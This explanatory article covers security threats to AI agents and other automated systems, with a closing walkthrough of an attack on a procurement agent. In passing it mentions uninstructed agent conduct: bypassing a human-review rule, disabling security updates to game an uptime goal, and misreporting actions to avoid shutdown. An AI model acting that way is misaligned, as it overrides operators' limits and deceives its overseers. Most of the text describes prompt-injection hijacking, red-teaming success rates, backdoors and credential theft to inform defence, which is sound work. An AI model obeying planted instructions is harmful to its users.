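# Security threats to automated systems: hijacking, interference, rogue behaviour and accountability

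## What counts as a security threat to an automated system

An automated system is a machine or program that acts in the world without a person approving each action, such as software that pays invoices, a driverless car or a drone. Outsiders can take over or disrupt such a system, and authorised users can use it to cause harm. Some systems, especially those built on AI models, can also go beyond what anyone told them to do. Security work aims to prevent these events, detect them and establish who is accountable. Much of this is ordinary computer security, but a break-in can lead to a signed contract or a collision as well as a stolen file.

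A purchasing agent, a delivery drone and a self-driving car are all automated systems. The purchasing agent is an AI agent, an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act towards a goal. It compares offers, writes to suppliers and approves payments. The drone carries a parcel along a route using satellite navigation and a radio link. The car steers using cameras, other sensors and maps, without a person approving each turn. Each system has an operator, the organisation that runs it and sets its task and limits. Here the operators are a company's buying department, a delivery firm and a taxi service. What counts as a threat depends a good deal on those limits, since a million-dollar payment may be routine for one operator's agent and a disaster for another's.

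### Who gave the order

Suppose an automated purchasing agent pays a supplier that does not exist. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in an invoice that the agent read. This is hijacking, in which an outsider makes a system serve the outsider's aims instead of its operator's. Or an employee authorised to use the agent may have told it to pay a shell company. This is misuse, in which a person deliberately directs a working system to a harmful end. It may also be that nobody asked for the payment, and the agent, trying to clear a backlog, bypassed the rule that sends new suppliers to a human reviewer. This is a control incident, in which an agent breaks its limits by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take.

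The entry in the company's books is the same whether the cause was a hijacking, misuse or a control incident, but the repair differs. After a hijacking, the operator has to check what the agent reads and who holds its credentials. After misuse, the operator has to look at the employee and at what the agent lets employees do. After a control incident, the operator has to examine the agent itself and the barriers around it.

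In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) distinguished hijacking from control incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. They count an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. An agent that obeys an instruction planted in an email is therefore acting on the attacker's instructions. The same applies to a model with a deliberate backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. An AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's server without anyone instructing it to causes both, a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity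 incident for the other company.

When NSA (2026) announced the document on 20 October, it described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent also acts outside its user's intent, so this wording includes cases that the three agencies had expressly excluded. Asking who gave the order separates hijacking from control incidents more clearly.

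Some cases are still hard to classify. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a May 2026 guide by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, describes one. A malicious insider asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both. It has permission to delete the logs, but the insider does not. This is misuse by the test above, but the agent is also a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its privileges to do things for people who lack the rights to do them themselves.

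The same guide describes a confused deputy case in which an outside attacker compromises a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's broad access, and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The term "confused deputy" thus refers to how the trick works, whoever is responsible. The logs in this scenario look legitimate because every step is taken under the agent's own identity, so an operator may need some time to find out what kind of incident it is dealing with.

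Plain malfunction is a safety problem. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) mentions malfunction, misuse and unintended actions as sources of harm, separately from attacks on AI systems. A drone that falls because its battery failed was not following an order or bypassing a rule, but the failure becomes a security problem if someone tampered with the battery.

### Interference and unauthorised systems

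Interference means disrupting a system's signals, sensors or computing resources without taking control of it. For example, an attacker might jam a drone's satellite navigation or blind a car's camera with a bright light. ASD's ACSC and its partners also describe "sponge attacks" on AI agents, which use up an agent's computing power, memory or calls to outside services until it cannot do its work. The line between interference and hijacking is thin when a system steers by the signal under attack. An attacker who feeds a drone false satellite positions, rather than just jamming the signal, can make it land where they choose, which is hijacking.

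An unauthorised system is one that runs or is present somewhere without the approval of those responsible for that place or network. A familiar example is a drone over an airport. In an office, it may be an AI agent that an employee has connected to the company's mailboxes without asking the IT department. Such a system may do exactly what its owner wants and still be unauthorised. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a trusted registry, a list of approved agents and their identities. They say developers should periodically compare the list with the agents actually running and deny access to any not listed. This does little against a hijacked agent, because that agent is already on the list.

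The word "rogue" tends to blur these differences. The six agencies use "rogue agents" to mean agents that an attacker has compromised and which then mislead the agents around them. In everyday talk about AI, the word more often means a system that has exceeded its limits on its own. In the broad sense, a rogue system is any system acting against its operator's limits, so anyone who uses the term has to specify whether an attacker was behind it.

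### The two official lists

On 8 January 2026 the US government published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which sought evidence from developers, operators and security researchers. NIST defined an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools to take a range of discretionary actions. It limited its questions to agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, such as making a payment.

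NIST named three kinds of risk. The first is adversarial attacks through data. An attacker can poison the data from which a model learns, or use indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in an email, web page or other material that the agent reads while working. The second is models with intentionally placed backdoors. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour may still threaten what computer security traditionally protects: the confidentiality of secrets, the integrity of data or the availability of services. NIST's example is specification gaming, in which a model meets the letter of its goal but defeats the purpose. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they require a restart.

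Attackers are responsible for the poisoned data, injected instructions and backdoors, but nobody orders the specification gaming. NIST's list has no separate category for misuse. NIST also deliberately excluded weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms or memory management; chatbots that do not act on their own; and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

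The request for information drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back their adoption. Commenters also largely agreed that established cybersecurity principles are still relevant but need adapting. NIST's list leaves out the older flaws that those principles address, which is a reason not to read it as a full inventory.

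The authors of the May guide began from the other end, with what an organisation can get wrong when it installs an agent. CISA (2026), in its notice of 1 May, names them as CISA itself, NSA, ASD's ACSC and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They divide the risks into five categories:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task needs, contrary to the principle of least privilege, or when someone steals or imitates its identity. The procurement agent belongs here: its operator gave it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts and reviewed the permissions only once, at the start.
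- Design and configuration risks come from outside components that nobody vetted, permission checks that happen only at start-up, and weak walls between agents. In the agencies' scenario an attacker compromises a scheduling component in a customer-support agent. The agent goes on relying on old authorisations, and the attacker moves across to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that act unexpectedly, cause harm or prove open to exploitation. Specification gaming falls under this heading, and so do prompt injection, data poisoning and an agent's misreporting of its own actions to avoid a shutdown.
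- Structural risks lie in the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. A small flaw in coordination can make agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until resources run short, while agents further down the line accept invented output as true.
- Accountability risks concern tracing. If planning, retrieval and execution agents each contribute to a wrongly approved payment and the logs are in fragments, it becomes hard to determine which component or design choice caused the error.

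The agencies sorted threats by where the weakness lies, so one incident can fall under several headings. Their procurement scenario illustrates privilege risk, but it also includes a configuration fault (permissions were reviewed only once), a structural weakness (other agents trusted the procurement agent blindly) and an accountability problem (the logs looked legitimate). NIST sorted threats by whether the model is under attack, backdoored or intact. The two lists overlap mainly on attacks through data and on the behaviour of intact models.

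| Threat | NIST, January 2026 | ASD's ACSC and partners, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, poisoned training data | Adversarial attacks | Behaviour; structure |
| Backdoor planted in a model | Backdoors | Not named |
| Harmful conduct of an intact model | Uncompromised models | Behaviour |
| Excess access, stolen identities, careless set-up | Set aside where other software shares the flaw | Privilege; design and configuration |
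| Exhaustion of computing resources | Not named | Structure |
| Actions that nobody can trace | Not named as a risk | Accountability |
| Insider misusing the operator's own agent | Not named | Behaviour |
| Agents used for cyberattacks on others | Excluded | No category |
| Jamming of a drone's or car's signals | Not named | Not named |

The agencies' risk categories omit backdoors, which is a little odd because the agencies do mention supply-chain tampering and model manipulation, and either could introduce a backdoor. The lack of attention to drones and cars is easier to explain, since the six agencies wrote mainly about agents built on large language models. NIST did ask how agents interact with machinery and connected devices, but it was interested in risks from the models inside the agents, and jamming a satellite signal can cause damage without involving a model.

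NIST has since returned to the subject of deliberate attacks. On 9 November it announced a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and countermeasures, which is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), organises its material by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This scheme has no obvious place for incidents that nobody directed.

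### Who advises, who specifies and who enforces

Cybersecurity agencies give advice, which carries no penalty of its own. The six agencies behind the May guide bluntly advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Standards bodies write the definitions, test methods and catalogues of controls that contracts and laws can later refer to. NIST does this in the United States, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) does it internationally. NIST (2026) said in January that the answers to its request would feed into voluntary guidelines.

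In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration can fine drone operators and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order car recalls. In the European Union, the Commission and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. The October document on control incidents was not written by anyone acting as a regulator, and all ten practices in it are voluntary.

NIST's AI centre, which issued the January request and co-wrote the October document, has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the October 2026 document it is called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to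 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluating AI systems for national security risks, but do not include enforcement.

The newer name comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The legal definition is unchanged, and old rules, contracts and grants are exempt. NIST at once retitled its general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017),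 which has a modification date of 30 September. The centre's name had changed by the middle of October. It appears in NIST's list of news items as CAISI in entries from around August and as CAISSI in the announcement of the October document. The NSA's counterpart is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center.

Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI" instead of "superintelligence". She also points out that "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But the "SI agents" in the federal documents of late 2026 are ordinary AI agents, since NIST's October definition of them repeats its January definition of AI agent systems almost word for word.

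## Hijacking through the text and data a system reads

To carry out an indirect prompt injection, such as the line hidden in the purchasing agent's invoice, an attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. If the agent handles email, anyone who knows its address can do that, without a password or a flaw in the company's mail server.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

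A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an incoming email all go into the same sequence. The developer can mark where the email begins and ends, but those markers are also just tokens in the sequence. Whether the model treats the email as information or as instructions to follow depends on what it learned in training, and no separate mechanism enforces the difference.

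Older software was vulnerable to a related attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Engineers remedied this by sending the application's own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never runs the input. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent remedy, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. One example in the article is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat it as part of the employer's instructions.

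A model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a document. An invoice, for example, states how much to pay, by when and into which account, and a purchasing agent is meant to act on it. The agent has to judge which requests its operator would want it to carry out, and an attacker can try to manipulate that judgement.

### From a received email to an unwanted action

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give an example that involves no money or stolen files. A user asks an AI agent to check the inbox for urgent messages. The agent calls its mail tool, which returns the messages as text. One looks like marketing, but an attacker wrote it and included text asking the agent to mark another message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary.

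The model's input now contains requests from both the user and the attacker. If the model follows the attacker's, it writes a command to mark the message as read. The software around the model carries out the command because the agent has permission to manage the inbox. The agent then gives the user a summary that doesn't mention the deadline, so the user has no reason to look further.

Every component here worked as designed, and the agent acted as a confused deputy, using the user's permissions on an outsider's behalf. The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. David C's rule of thumb is to imagine giving the attacker direct access to them. For an email assistant that can only sort messages, the worst case is a missed deadline or a misleading summary, while for a purchasing agent it may be the loss of the company's bank balance.

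### NIST's hijacking evaluation

In January 2025 CAISI, NIST's AI centre, published a test of how often such attacks succeed. The technical blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, covers agents running on the upgraded October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task" placed in data the agent will read while doing the user's task. The hijacking counts as successful if the agent completes the injection task.

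Claude 3.5 Sonnet was one of the most resistant models that AgentDojo's makers had tested. Staff from the centre and specialists from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks tailored to it, using a random sample of the workspace tasks, and tested them on workspace tasks they had held back. Tailoring the attacks raised the success rate against this model from 11% for the strongest attack already in AgentDojo to 81% for the strongest new one.

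The testers wrote the new attacks for the workspace setting, but the attacks also worked in the other three. A real attacker may therefore not need to know the target's set-up in detail.

CAISI also added injection tasks that AgentDojo lacked, including running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently complied with all three. The average success rate across a set of five injection tasks was 57%, but it varied widely by task: getting the agent to run a malicious script worked often, while large-scale file theft worked much less often. Averaging gives a harmless email the same weight as a ransom demand, so the testers recommended also reporting each task separately.

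### The red-teaming competition

In NIST's test, a small group of specialists attacked one model. In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, opened the work to the public in a red-teaming competition, in which participants play the attacker to expose weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 distinct attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Participants hijacked every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights this result, the one that matters most to a buyer.

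The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools such as shopping or banking services, agents that write code, and agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

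These rates are lower than the overall rates of hijacking because they count only attacks that stayed hidden. About 16% of the attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and roughly half of those also stayed hidden. The overall rate is more relevant to an operator worried about any fraudulent payment, hidden or not.

These rates are not comparable with NIST's 81%, which was the rate for the single best attack by professionals, because they include beginners' efforts and early drafts. But participants could also see the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages an outsider would seldom have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. That seems a little strong, since a skilled attacker should do better than an average that includes so many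 weak attempts.

Attacks that succeeded against one model could also work on others. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An operator that uses a second company's model as a backup cannot count on it to withstand an attack that has beaten the first.

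A model's general ability did not reliably predict its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between scores on that test and vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant.

### Success rates in 2026

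Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and developers now publish their own results. In OpenAI's August figures for its three GPT-5.6 models, indirect injections succeeded on average 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the rules, succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the first of these models, so agents remain more vulnerable to the text they read while working than to attacks by their users.

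Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 look better still. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the attack success rate for browser agents fell to zero across 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets, up to about 2.3% of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. In September, Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external test of indirect injection.

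The newest figures are less reassuring. In November, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested seven models against an automated attacker that learned from its failures. The most resistant was Google's own Gemini 4 Argon, which withstood the attacker in 87 of 100 scenarios when limited to 150 tries per scenario, and in 66 at the full budget of up to 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the full budget in ten scenarios. Three models with published weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in one.

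Two features of the test made hijacking easier than it would be in a finished product. The researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its Gemini models. They also had the attacker aim for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the agent was booking a tutor, so a model could not block the attack just by refusing dangerous actions. They chose such actions to test whether a model keeps to its user's request at all, and because an attacker can combine harmless steps into a harmful act. In a smaller trial with those defences switched on, their method still hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 tries.

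Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is compatible with Gemini 4 Argon's loss in 34 scenarios, because attacks made for the target can succeed where known attacks fail. NIST found the same gap in 2025. The attacker's strength also mattered, since Gemini 4 Argon held out in all 100 scenarios for 150 tries against each of three weaker Gemini models.

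### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A low success rate protects an operator only if attackers cannot keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

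Real attempts are not independent, as three tests of Claude models show. NIST's testers tried each of their five injection tasks 25 times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 100 tries. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the report Anthropic published with the model in February 2026. The last column below applies the formula to the rate for one try.

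| Model and test | One try | Observed after repeated tries | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five injection tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |

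Repetition helped the attacker in every row, but by less than the formula predicts, mainly because an average rate mixes easy cases with hard ones. If an attack always works in two of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 98, it succeeds in 2% of the scenarios whether the attacker tries once or a hundred times in each. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. The average number of successes is the same whether or not the tries are independent. A hundred tries at 2% produce two successes on average, whether they are spread over many operators or all fall on one.

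Dependence can also favour the attacker, because one who studies each failure has a better chance the next time. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 tries. At a constant success rate per try, they would have succeeded in about 26 by the 320th try, but they succeeded in 34. With so few scenarios, part of the difference may be chance, though the researchers designed their attacker to learn. In practice, an operator who monitors the agent may also notice the failed attempts and block their source.

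The formula also requires the success rate for a single attempt. The Decoder's report on Claude Opus 5 mentions a success rate of 2.0% in a Gray Swan test, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, but this is the rate after 15 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of success over 100 attempts is about 13%. Treating 2.0% as the rate for one attempt would incorrectly give 87%.

### Defences and their cost

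A defender can train the model to ignore planted instructions, filter what reaches it, limit what the agent may do after reading untrusted text, or have a person approve its actions. Developers usually use several of these together, and published figures often give only their combined effect.

Training has clearly made models more resistant to these attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) exposed Gemini to attacks during training and reported that fewer then succeeded, without a significant loss of performance on normal tasks, but warned that no model is completely immune. VentureBeat later reported that in Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, 50.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. However, the protection is specific to the attacks that trainers anticipated. The Claude model that NIST tested was much more robust than its predecessor against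 the old attacks, but the new ones still succeeded. Meta's SecAlign-70B comes from research on training models to keep instructions separate from data, yet it belongs to the group of models that Dziemian and colleagues found generally less robust.

Letting a model reason at length before it acts has had mixed effects. Of the attacks rerun on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with reasoning on and 35% with it off. In the tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards, 0.5% of attempts succeeded with reasoning on and none with it off.

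Good filters and other safeguards outside the model can protect a system more than another round of training. Anthropic tested its Chrome browser agent with an attacker that combined many known techniques. The attacker's success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.0% without safeguards, 7.6% with an older set and 1.4% with an improved one. For Opus 4.8, the safeguards reduced the rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. But safeguards protect less well against repeated attempts. On the graphical interface, 200 tries at Opus 4.6 led to a 78.6% success rate without safeguards and still 57.1% with them.

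David C points out that a filter that blocks known phrases is of little use, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. Other filters use a second AI model to classify incoming text, and Google includes such classifiers in Gemini. They have the same difficulty as the model they protect in telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, since ordinary business mail is full of requests. A stricter filter will hold back more genuine invoices, which someone then has to release by hand.

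Developers can separate trusted from untrusted material in two ways. The weaker way is to label outside text as data and rely on the model to treat it as data. David C cites work by Microsoft in which this made injection harder, but the protection still depends on the model's behaviour. The stronger way is to have ordinary software withdraw permissions from the agent as soon as it handles outside text. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do no more than the stranger could. It also could not pay an invoice attached to the email, so the operator has to add a second step or a second agent, which makes the agent less convenient to use.

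This applies least privilege from moment to moment, and the choice of environment has a similar effect. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed, even without safeguards, although the same model was very exposed on a graphical interface.

Human approval is the hardest of these defences to judge. Neither NIST's evaluation nor the competition had a person confirming the agent's actions, so their results do not measure how many hijackings approval would have stopped. Google has built user confirmations into Gemini. The competition suggests how such confirmations might fail. A hijacked agent can give its user a false account of what it has done, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the full logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A useful confirmation would therefore have to show the action itself, including the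 payee and the amount, rather than the agent's description of it. Approval also takes time and attention, and a buyer who has to confirm 200 routine payments a day is unlikely to look closely at a malicious one.

### Containment or guarantees

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy, and that operators should reduce its likelihood and limit its damage. If an operator cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. The article advises buyers to beware of any product whose makers say it can stop prompt injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on Opus 5. That model's results are the best evidence against this view, but they come from tests, and Gemini's results show how quickly a better attacker can make such results worse.

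Other researchers accept that the model can be fooled and design the system to limit the harm. Kurakin and colleagues name two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES, which use established principles of systems security. Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL, in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another model, which has no access to tools, extracts values such as dates or amounts from the untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the plan and, before each action, checks where the values came from and whether they may be used in this way. An instruction hidden in an email can therefore alter a value but cannot add a step to the plan.

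The guarantee holds because it depends on software that enforces fixed rules, not on a model's judgement, but it covers less than the word suggests. If the plan is to pay an invoice and the invoice contains a false account number, the system will pay the wrong account unless another rule checks the number against the supplier's records. A summary of a dishonest email can still mislead its reader. Some tasks also do not allow a fixed plan, such as when a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a colleague's message.

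The two positions conflict less than they appear to. David C's claim concerns the model, while the guarantee concerns the system around it, and David C also recommends fixed safeguards outside the model and cites the CaMeL work. The remaining dispute is over how many useful tasks fit within such limits. A purchasing agent that pays known suppliers against matching orders can probably do much of its work within them. A general assistant with access to a person's mail, files and browser is much harder to confine, and containment is the more realistic aim for it at present.

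### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker can also prepare a hijacking before the operator installs the system, by poisoning the model's training data. The America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, uses "hijacking" only for taking control of an agent in use and treats poisoning as a separate kind of attack. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, or hidden behaviour, in a model. Someone with access to the model during development could also train the behaviour into it directly.

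A model with a backdoor may behave normally in every test that does not include its trigger. The trigger can be an innocent phrase in an email, so an input filter has nothing suspicious to detect. Blocking the sender does not help for long, because anyone who knows the trigger can use it. The fault is in the model, so the operator has to replace or retrain it, and may depend on its developer to do so. Limits on the agent's tools still work, because they apply whatever causes the model's behaviour.

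## Takeover through stolen identities, excess permissions and outside components

An attacker can sometimes use an agent's authority without deceiving its model. A payment system accepts an order because it arrives with a valid key or token, so anyone who holds a purchasing agent's credentials can order payments in its name. The training and filters that protect the model do not help if it receives no input from the attacker.

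An attacker can compromise a minor component and use the access that the operator granted to the whole agent, without stealing any credentials. That access is often far too broad. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Some systems check permissions only at startup, so a component that is compromised later keeps its rights. An attacker can also publish a malicious tool under a familiar name and wait for a developer or an agent to use it.

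### Stolen tokens

In August 2025 attackers stole data from companies that used Drift, the software firm Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales enquiries. These companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce. Google Threat Intelligence Group said in a public advisory later that month that the attackers had used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. CyberScoop reported that the Google group knew of more than 700 potential victims.

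The tokens came from OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account at another service without knowing the password. The customer approves the connection once, and the program receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from whoever presents them. They usually expire fairly soon, so the program also holds a refresh token to get new ones. The attackers stole both kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025), so they would not have lost access when the access tokens expired.

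Some customers had connected Drift to other services. *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*, by the cloud security company Wiz, adds that on 9 August the attackers used stolen tokens to enter a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked tokens, but Wiz also advised customers to replace the credentials of every application connected to their Drift account.

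Developers can make a stolen token much less useful by tying it to a cryptographic key. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, recommends doing this with an OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. The program creates a public key and a matching private key, keeps the private one secret, and obtains a token that is valid only with that key. It signs each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature with the public one. NIST says credentials often lie unprotected in logs and configuration files, but a thief who finds a token there cannot produce the signature. The method fails if the attacker controls the computer that holds the private key.

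### A malicious tool under a familiar name

Squatting means publishing a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that agents tend to prefer tools with persuasive descriptions, so an agent may choose a malicious tool over a legitimate one without an attacker breaking into any system. Once in use, the malicious tool receives whatever the agent sends it and can return text that the model may treat as instructions. Some tools also load further packages while they run, which the operator may not have examined.

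The OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an AI-generated incident monitor entry dated 29 April, describes how a malicious package got into an autonomous cryptocurrency trading agent. According to the entry, Anthropic's Claude Opus co-wrote the code change that added the package from npm, a public collection of JavaScript components. A human programmer could have added the same package. The entry links the malware to the North Korean group Famous Chollima and says it enabled the theft of crypto assets and sensitive data. The attackers did not have to manipulate the agent's model, because their code was already part of the product.

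The agencies' main defence is an allow list of approved tools and versions, which the operator rechecks regularly. They also recommend a software bill of materials, an inventory of the components inside a product, so that an operator can quickly check whether the product contains a package found to be malicious. To detect later tampering, the operator can store a cryptographic hash of each approved version, a kind of fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The hash does not help if the version was already malicious when the operator approved it, or if the tool runs on a supplier's server, where the operator never sees the file.

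### The procurement agent, step by step

In the May 2026 guide, the procurement agent's operator gave it broad access so that purchases would go through without delay. The attack starts when an attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, such as a currency converter.

An allow list might have stopped the attack if the attacker had to replace an approved version with an altered one. But if the altered converter runs on its supplier's server, it still matches the name and version on the list, and the attack continues.

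The converter needs only an amount and two currency codes. But it runs with the agent's credentials, so the attacker has access to the contracts and the finance systems. A separate identity for the converter would have prevented this. ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent to have its own keys or certificates, so that other systems can check its signatures and grant it rights of its own. If the operator extends this to tools, the converter is allowed only to look up exchange rates, and its request to open a contract fails even if the agent has broad rights.

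Short-lived credentials would have helped less. They block an attacker who copied the agent's key last week, but the compromised converter may receive a new credential with every job.

The attacker next sends carefully worded requests through the agent to change a contract. The contract archive checks that the agent may edit contracts and accepts the requests. The agent is now a confused deputy, because nobody has checked whether the party behind the requests could have edited the contract directly. The agencies recommend a central policy service that decides on every request when it is made. It can consider which agent made the request, for whom and why. A rule might allow a contract change only if a named buyer has opened a renewal for that contract. The converter is not acting for such a buyer, so the service would refuse.

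Checking each request also lets an operator withdraw rights at once. The customer-support agent in the guide lacked this safeguard because it relied on permission decisions made at start-up. If software stores such decisions, removing a compromised component from the list of approved users may have no effect until the system restarts. But frequent checks achieve little if the rule is crude. A policy service that checks only whether a component is on the list will keep approving a compromised one until someone discovers the break-in.

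After changing the contract, the attacker approves a payment. Separation of duties could have stopped this even if every earlier control had failed. The agencies suggest splitting the work among an "orchestrator" that assigns tasks, a "reader" that gathers information and an "actuator" that carries out actions. The agent that edits contracts would then lack permission to release money. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and a person's approval as well for high-stakes ones. The same planted text may mislead several agents built on the same model, so requiring them to agree provides only weak protection against prompt injection. It protects better against stolen credentials, because the thief needs more than one set.

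The scenario raises no alarm because the logs show a trusted agent acting within its permissions. If the converter had its own identity, its attempt to open a contract would appear under that identity and be easy to spot.

### When one agent trusts another

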